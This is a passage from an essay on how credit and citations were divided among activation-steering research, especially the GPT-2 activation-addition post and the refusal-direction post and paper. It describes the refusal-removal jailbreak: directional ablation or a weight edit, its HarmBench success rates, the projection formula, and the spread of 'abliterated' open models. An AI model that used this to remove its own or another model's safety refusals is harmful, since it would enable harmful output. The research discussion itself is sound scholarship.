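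Nanda agreed on X that Zou and Dan H's work was highly relevant and said that he would cite it. Zou and Dan H wrote that this settled the matter, provided the paper covered their work fairly. A final addition to the comment said that leaving out the citation was not a big deal if LessWrong was a place for rough drafts, but would be a bigger one if people expected others to cite the post.

In her argument with Dan H, Rimsky had held that people should be free to post research updates without a complete literature review, though a paper should discuss Zou's work. Dan H agreed, as long as the writers did not expect anyone to cite the update. He argued that anyone who adds a citation entry to a post is asking for academic credit and should also give it. Otherwise, researchers would have reason to post daily notes to claim ideas, in a "race to the bottom" like the one he had warned of during the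 argument over the GPT-2 post.

This rule is sensible because it does not require every rough note to look like a paper. Turner's group followed it in 2023, when they offered a citation and also reviewed related work. The rule's weakness is that writers do not control who cites them. Deleting the citation entry changed what Arditi's group asked for, but anyone who found the result useful could still cite the post, and readers had no reason to trust its claims less.

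### How the paper credited earlier work

Arditi and colleagues released their preprint on 17 June 2024. They say in the introduction that rapid progress in mechanistic interpretability and activation steering inspired the work, and for steering they cite Zou's paper, ActAdd and CAA together. Across the introduction they cite Zou's paper and CAA four times each and ActAdd three times. The citations divide the credit more finely than the argument in the comments had:

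- **Harmlessness as a direction.** They cite Zou's group first, with two other papers.
- **Contrasting pairs of inputs.** They cite Burns, Zou and Rimsky and their colleagues. This is the right place for Burns, whom the post had listed for the wrong thing.
- **The difference in means.** They cite CAA, a paper by Marks and Tegmark on directions for truth, and Belrose, but not Zou.
- **Steering toward a topic.** They cite ActAdd for showing that a topic can be a direction.

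Leaving Zou out of the list for the difference in means is defensible because his group's main method was principal component analysis, although the difference in means did best in one of their own comparisons. The introduction has no direct comparison with Section 6.2. The related-work section that Arditi's group added to the post within a day is more useful for that comparison, because it shows what Zou's group found and where the new result begins.

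In their methods section, Arditi and colleagues call one of their two interventions "activation addition", the name Turner's group had given its method, without a citation there. The intervention adds an averaged vector at every token position, which is closer to CAA than to the Turner group's method. The name had evidently become a generic term.

"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" uses the word "novel" in its abstract only for the jailbreak that edits the weights. It later presents the jailbreak's simplicity as an advantage, since the method needs neither gradient-based optimization nor examples of harmful answers. Turner's group had made a similar case for ActAdd. The paper also claims that the refusal direction is "necessary and sufficient for refusal", and supports necessity and sufficiency with one experiment each. Zou's group had evidence only for sufficiency.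 Arditi had defended this distinction in April, although "necessary" turned out to be too strong for refusals unrelated to safety.

The preprint also addressed a separate complaint about how much credit the work deserved. Some commenters doubted that it was a success for interpretability because the group had not shown that the method beat well-tuned alternatives. Nanda thought the group had tentatively succeeded, though by less than he would have liked, and asked whether matching the best jailbreaks on HarmBench, a standard test, would change a critic's mind. The critic wanted the method to beat the best jailbreaks under the same assumptions. On the Qwen models, editing the weights did about as well as an automated search that tailors a string to each request, which met Nanda's standard but not the critic's. The edit succeeded 79.2% of the time and the search 79.5% on the 7-billion-parameter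 model, and 84.3% and 83.5% on the 14-billion-parameter model. The edit met neither standard on the smallest Llama 2 model with its default system prompt, where it succeeded 22.6% of the time and the search 34.5%.

### From the acknowledgements to the author list

The post credits its result to five people. Arditi discovered that removing one direction bypasses refusal and came up with the weight edit, and he and Obeso ran all the experiments reported in the post. Aaquib Syed had run early tests of interventions on directions, and Nanda and Wes Gurnee gave guidance. The preprint has seven authors, adding Rimsky and Paleka, the two people the post had thanked for conversations and review.

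It is not unusual for reviewers of a draft to join a project with months of work left, and Rimsky had supervised the research that led to it. But her joining affects how to read the citations, because when the paper credits CAA for contrasting pairs and the difference in means, one of its authors is crediting her own work. She had defended the post in April, as someone outside the research group, less than two months before her name appeared on the paper. The June version lists her as Nina Rimsky, while the 30 October revision and the NeurIPS version list her as Nina Panickssery, so a reader comparing the author lists of the CAA preprint and the published refusal paper could easily miss that they share an author.

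## How do later papers cite the two posts, and what do they credit them with?

For a time, each post was the only citable version of its result. Turner's group published the GPT-2 post on 13 May 2023 and the first arXiv version of the ActAdd paper 99 days later, on 20 August. Between those dates, Li and colleagues released *Inference-Time Intervention*, and Rimsky published a forum post on steering sycophancy on 9 August. The refusal post appeared on 27 April 2024, 51 days before Arditi and colleagues released their preprint on 17 June.

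Forum readers could also learn about the subject from LessWrong's *Activation Engineering* (2023), a reference page that defines the term as directly manipulating the activation vectors inside a trained model. David Udell, a co-author of the GPT-2 post, last edited its text on 29 August 2023. The page lists the GPT-2 post first, so a newcomer who started there would find the work of Turner's group before any earlier academic papers.

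Forum writers kept linking to the refusal post after the paper came out. Not counting comments and duplicates, the site lists 21 later posts that link to *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, dated between May 2024 and March 2026. Five came out before the preprint, including a set of questions and answers about SB 1047, a proposed AI safety law in California. The writers of the other 16 could have linked to the paper instead, though some may have linked to both. The title of one, *Base LLMs refuse too*, contradicts the post's assumption that models learn to refuse only in fine-tuning. Citation indexes mostly cover academic papers, so links like these rarely add to a work's citation count.

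### What the citing works use each result for

Several of the academic papers come from groups that had no part in either post. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* is by Majd Hawasly and colleagues at the Qatar Computing Research Institute, and Piras and colleagues work at the universities of Cagliari and Genoa. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, by Lukasz Bartoszcze and colleagues, has authors at Wisent AI, Amazon and several universities. *Refusal Direction Is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* extends the refusal result beyond English to 14 languages.

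The works in the table are a hand-picked sample, so they illustrate kinds of citation but can't show how common each kind is.

| Citing work | What it cites | Words or purpose of the citation | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues, 2023 | The GPT-2 post and the ActAdd preprint | "culmination of a series of blog posts" | Earlier method and baseline |
| Refusal post, April 2024 | Turner's work, dated 2023 | Second in a list of six works that steer with a concept's direction | One method among several |
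| Arditi and colleagues, 2024 | The ActAdd paper | Evidence that a topic can be a direction | One method among several |
| Wehner and colleagues, 2025 | The ActAdd paper, dated 2024 | "Initial work on Activation Steering" | Origin, shared with *Inference-Time Intervention* |
| Wehner and colleagues, 2025 | The refusal paper | Choosing the layer and token by testing the resulting vector | Source of a technique |
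| Bartoszcze and colleagues, 2025 | The ActAdd paper, under its first title | "developed in parallel" | One method among several |
| *Refusal Direction Is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* | The refusal result | "Recent research has revealed" | Finding to extend |
| Piras and colleagues, 2026 | The refusal paper | "recent work encoded refusal behavior as a single direction" | Baseline and claim under test |
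| Hawasly and colleagues, 2026 | The refusal paper, dated 2022 | "Prior work argues" | Claim under test |

Researchers tend to cite the GPT-2 work in lists of methods and the refusal work as a finding to build on or attack. All three papers on refusal by outside groups mention the single direction near the start, but they describe it differently. *Refusal Direction Is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* uses the word "revealed", which presents the direction as a fact about models. Piras's group writes that earlier researchers "encoded" refusal as a single direction, which sounds more like a choice those researchers made. Hawasly's group uses "argues" in the abstract, but writes in the introduction that Arditi's group "identified a remarkably simple underlying mechanism", which is closer to "revealed".

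Hawasly and colleagues object that this mechanism puts many kinds of safety violation into one class and leaves open whether other refusals work the same way. That is a fair description of what Arditi's group did, since it compared only harmful instructions with harmless ones. Although Hawasly's group disputes the main claim of Arditi's paper, it follows that paper in computing its averages from 32 prompts of each kind, which it calls a standard unit.

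Piras and colleagues abbreviate the earlier approach to "SD", for single direction, and use it as a baseline throughout. In their abstract they call the difference in means "the prior work's" technique. Someone who reads only the abstract could think that Arditi's group invented the difference in means, but Arditi's own paper cites CAA and others for it. In the body, Piras's group credits the idea that concepts are directions to Park and colleagues, who studied it as a general hypothesis about language models.

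### How two surveys describe the start of the field

In February 2025, two groups released surveys of representation engineering. Wehner and colleagues called theirs the first comprehensive survey of the field for language models, and Bartoszcze and colleagues called theirs the first study to review work in the field. Presumably neither group knew about the other's survey while writing, so the convention on concurrent work covers this case.

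Wehner's group collected information from more than 130 papers and fitted all the methods into one scheme. A researcher first finds how the model represents a concept, then uses what they found to change the model's activations:

$RI(M, S) \to o \qquad\qquad F(a, o) \to a'$

Here $RI$ stands for representation identification, $M$ is the model, $S$ is a set of texts and $o$ is the "concept operator", usually a vector. $F$ is the rule that turns an activation $a$ into the steered activation $a'$. Both posts fit this scheme. In the GPT-2 post's best-known example, $S$ is the pair "Love" and "Hate", $o$ is the difference between their activations, and $F$ adds a multiple of $o$. In the refusal post, $S$ is the harmful and harmless instructions, $o$ is the refusal direction, and $F$ either adds the direction or projects it out.

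A second rule in the scheme covers methods that change a model's weights, as Arditi's weight edit does. Wehner's group chose the name "representation engineering" because it covers these methods too, and they mention activation engineering and activation steering as names that are sometimes used. Their reason is sound, but their choice gives the field the term from Zou's group and makes the term from Turner's group an alternative.

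The survey divides methods for finding a representation into three groups. In "input reading", a researcher runs the model on chosen texts and calculates a vector from the activations. In "output optimization", an algorithm adjusts the activations until the model produces the desired text. In "unsupervised feature learning", which includes sparse autoencoders, an algorithm finds many features and the researcher then works out what they represent. ActAdd, CAA and Zou's reading vectors belong to the first group, and the method of Subramani and colleagues belongs to the second.

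The boundary between the first two groups is almost exactly the one Turner's group drew in 2023 with the words "without using machine optimization". Wehner's group evidently thought this distinction important enough to organise a whole literature around it. That counts against jsteinhardt's view that the methods were variations on one idea, but it does not show who first moved from one kind of method to the other.

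In their survey, Wehner's group names ActAdd and *Inference-Time Intervention* as the initial work on activation steering, and calls these two and Zou's paper the area's three seminal papers. Subramani's group had published its steering vectors in 2022, and its method fits the survey's definition of the field. Omitting it from the initial work makes sense only if "activation steering" means, more narrowly, steering with vectors computed from contrasting inputs, which is how Wehner's group goes on to describe that work. The survey's main comment on Subramani's method is that a vector found for one input doesn't work on others.

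Elsewhere in the survey, Wehner's group cites ActAdd and work by Liu and colleagues for taking the difference between a single pair of inputs, and adds that researchers have since found that larger sets of inputs give better vectors. The group cites CAA and two other papers for the difference in means.

One of their citations contains a small error. In a passage on choosing the inputs for a vector, they cite Turner's paper for sorting texts by whether they contain wedding-related words. Turner's group did sort web pages this way, but only to test the vector, which they made from the word "weddings" and a space. The citation therefore credits ActAdd with sorting texts to make a vector, though the method was notable for not needing that step.

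### Parallel work or successors?

Bartoszcze and colleagues start from a simple formula for a steering vector:

$v = \text{Rep}(M, T^{+}) - \text{Rep}(M, T^{-}), \qquad R' = R + \alpha v$

$\text{Rep}$ gives the model's activations for a prompt, $T^{+}$ and $T^{-}$ are prompts for and against the concept, and $\alpha$ is the coefficient. According to the survey, this framework "has been developed in parallel" across representation engineering, CAA, *Inference-Time Intervention* and ActAdd.

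With one prompt on each side, the shared formula is ActAdd. The other methods differ in how they calculate the vector or where they apply it. Yet ActAdd comes last of the four in that sentence, and fifth in the survey's table, after Subramani's steering vectors, representation engineering, CAA and *Inference-Time Intervention*. The table is not in date order, so it is not evidence of who the authors think came first.

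The phrase "in parallel" is right for *Inference-Time Intervention*, which appeared 24 days after the GPT-2 post, too soon for Li's group to have developed its method in response. It is generous to Zou's group, which published its paper almost five months after the post and wrote that it was building on this line of work. It is wrong for CAA, which Turner co-wrote.

In their ICLR text, Turner and colleagues treated only Li's work as independent of theirs, and listed representation engineering and the work of Liu's group on "in-context vectors" as successors. They have an interest in that account, but it fits the record better than "in parallel" does. They also traced steering further back than either survey did, calling *Plug and Play Language Models* (2020) "an early antecedent".

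Both surveys and the ICLR text mention ActAdd, *Inference-Time Intervention*, representation engineering and Subramani's steering vectors, but none names a single work as the first. Wehner's group describes two joint starting points, Bartoszcze's group describes parallel development, and Turner's group describes an antecedent followed by several stages. None of the groups puts representation engineering first, although the field now usually goes by that name.

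Shorter accounts are more likely to leave out Subramani, as Zou's paper does. The refusal post lists Li, Turner, Zou, Marks, Tigges and Rimsky, in that order. Li, Turner, Zou and Rimsky released their preprints in the same order, whereas going by the date of the GPT-2 post would have put Turner before Li. The list isn't presented as a claim about priority, but it happens to follow Dan H's rule of going by arXiv dates.

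### One operation with two sources

The operation that removes a direction from an activation has different owners in different papers. Bartoszcze and colleagues give it as

$R' = R - \frac{R^{\top}v}{|v|^2}\,v$

and refer readers to Zou's paper for details. Piras and colleagues call the same operation the "Ablation Operator", write it with the direction already scaled to length 1, and credit Arditi's paper.

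The two formulas are identical, because dividing by the squared length has the same effect as scaling the direction to length 1 first. With the toy activation (5, 5) and the unscaled vector (3, 4), the first formula subtracts 1.4 × (3, 4) and leaves (0.8, −0.6), the same result as before.

Zou's group published the formula first, so it has the better claim to the operation. Piras's group accurately says that Arditi's group proposed its operator "to manipulate refusal". A reader who overlooked those three words would credit Arditi's group with a general technique, which was the kind of misunderstanding that worried Zou and Dan H in April 2024.

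Bartoszcze's group makes a less defensible choice when discussing security. It mentions attacks that reduce refusals by intervening directly in a model's representations, which is what the refusal post is known for, but cites the same reference it used a few lines earlier for circuit breakers, a method for stopping a model from producing harmful output. Arditi's paper would have been the obvious one to cite.

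### Changing years, titles and surnames

Even when researchers cite the right work, they may describe it in ways that make it look like something else.

| Work | One form of the citation | Another form |
|---|---|---|
| ActAdd paper | Dated 2024, in Wehner and colleagues | Dated 2023 but with the later title, in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) |
| CAA paper | Panickssery and colleagues, in Wehner and colleagues | Rimsky and colleagues, in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) |
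| Representation engineering paper | Dated 2023, in *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) | Dated 2025, as a second entry in the same reference list |
| Refusal paper | Dated 2024, in Piras and colleagues | Dated 2022, in Hawasly and colleagues |

The citation year matters most for ActAdd. Wehner's survey cites "Turner et al., 2024" beside "Li et al., 2023a", and Zou's paper is also dated 2023. Readers who go by the years will think Turner's group came after both, even though the survey credits it with initial work in the same sentence. The date is not exactly an error, because the paper's fourth and fifth versions came out in June and October 2024, and an author citing the latest version has good reason to use its year.

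*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* has the opposite combination in its entry, which gives the year of the first version but the later title and the name of Juan Vazquez, who was not an author in August 2023. This makes it look as though the group had proposed "activation engineering" in a paper title from the start, but the first title was about steering "without optimization", the claim that had caused more argument.

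NASA's Astrophysics Data System, an index that also covers arXiv, mixes the versions in the same way. Its record gives the publication date as August 2023 but has the abstract from October 2024, which reports state-of-the-art results on models including Llama 3, which Meta released in April 2024. A researcher who follows a citation to this record will therefore find the group's strongest claim about its method with too early a date and no sign that Turner and colleagues later withdrew it.

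Citations of CAA can be confusing because its first author changed surname. Wehner's group and *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* both cite the paper with the year 2024, but a reader who compares "Panickssery et al., 2024" with "Rimsky et al., 2024" could take them for two papers. The refusal paper has a smaller inconsistency in its author order. The NeurIPS proceedings list Daniel Paleka before Nina Panickssery, while the website Paper Digest lists them in the opposite order.

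*High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* also cites Wehner's survey, as published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. The wording of credit matters more in a survey than in an ordinary paper, because some later authors will take the field's history from the survey without reading the posts.

### What Nanda thinks the refusal paper got credit for by accident

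In a comment under the post, Nanda looked back at its influence and said that people wrongly believe the refusal paper introduced steering vectors. He also thought the paper had "accidentally claimed some credit" for the broader finding that models often represent concepts as single directions.

According to Nanda, the idea that most concepts are single directions was already standard wisdom when the group did the work, and he did not think the refusal result was a big deal. Arditi had come up with the single direction as a fallback from the search for a refusal circuit. Nanda now thinks he underestimated the result. He attributes its success to its application, because making a model stop refusing is easy to see and hard to fake. Many readers had also never come across the idea that concepts are often directions, so they gave some of the credit for it to the demonstration where they learned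 it.

His explanation is convincing, though he bases it on what people have told him and does not claim to have counted. It could also be true without anyone having behaved badly, because both the post's added related-work section and the paper's introduction credit earlier steering work. People can still remember the striking example and forget the paragraph on where the method came from.

The paper's methods section uses the name "activation addition" without a citation. This may have contributed to the belief about steering vectors, but it's probably a minor cause compared with the appeal of the result.

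Bartoszcze and colleagues do not credit the refusal work with the broad finding, which they call the linear representation hypothesis. They trace the early evidence for it to word2vec, then cite work on factual recall and truthfulness, including *Inference-Time Intervention*. They say the evidence is much better for the weak form of the hypothesis, in which some features are linear, than for the strong form, in which all are. Nanda's working assumption, that most concepts are single directions, lies between the two.

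The refusal result is one good example in that evidence. It shows that a direction can control an important behaviour in a range of models, but not how many other concepts work the same way. So the refusal paper could not have established the broad idea, even if nobody had proposed it before 2024.

Turner had complained of the opposite problem, that his group's maze and GPT-2 work was under-cited. The two complaints are compatible, because a newcomer who thinks the refusal paper invented steering vectors credits it instead of Subramani's, Turner's, Li's, Zou's and Rimsky's groups.

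### Citation counts and influence outside papers

In the same comment, Nanda said the refusal paper had more than 400 citations, the most of any paper he had supervised in the MATS programme. In its March 2026 edition, Paper Digest ranked the refusal paper as the 15th most influential paper of NeurIPS 2024 and the CAA paper as the 10th most influential of ACL 2024.

Those ranks don't show that CAA has had more influence, because each list covers a single conference and NeurIPS publishes far more papers than ACL. Neither list could include ActAdd, which NASA's index has only as an arXiv preprint, so ranking by conference omits the GPT-2 work but includes two papers that cite it.

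Much of the refusal paper's influence also does not show up in citations. Nanda wrote that it had inspired at least some research within all the frontier labs, and that for a time people often named it when he asked what had drawn them to mechanistic interpretability. He counted about 5,000 models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, with "abliterated" in their names, a term for an adaptation of the refusal technique. Three of them had more than 100,000 downloads each. People who download such a model have no reason to cite anything, and the name does not mention Arditi's group or the earlier work that the technique depends on.

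Nanda had not expected this demand. Before publication, he reasoned that anyone who wanted an open model without safeguards could already fine-tune one cheaply. He now thinks he underestimated how much easier and cheaper the new method was, and how much other people's good libraries and tutorials would help it spread. He still believes that people would have had jailbroken open models either way, and that the paper's effect on research has mattered more.
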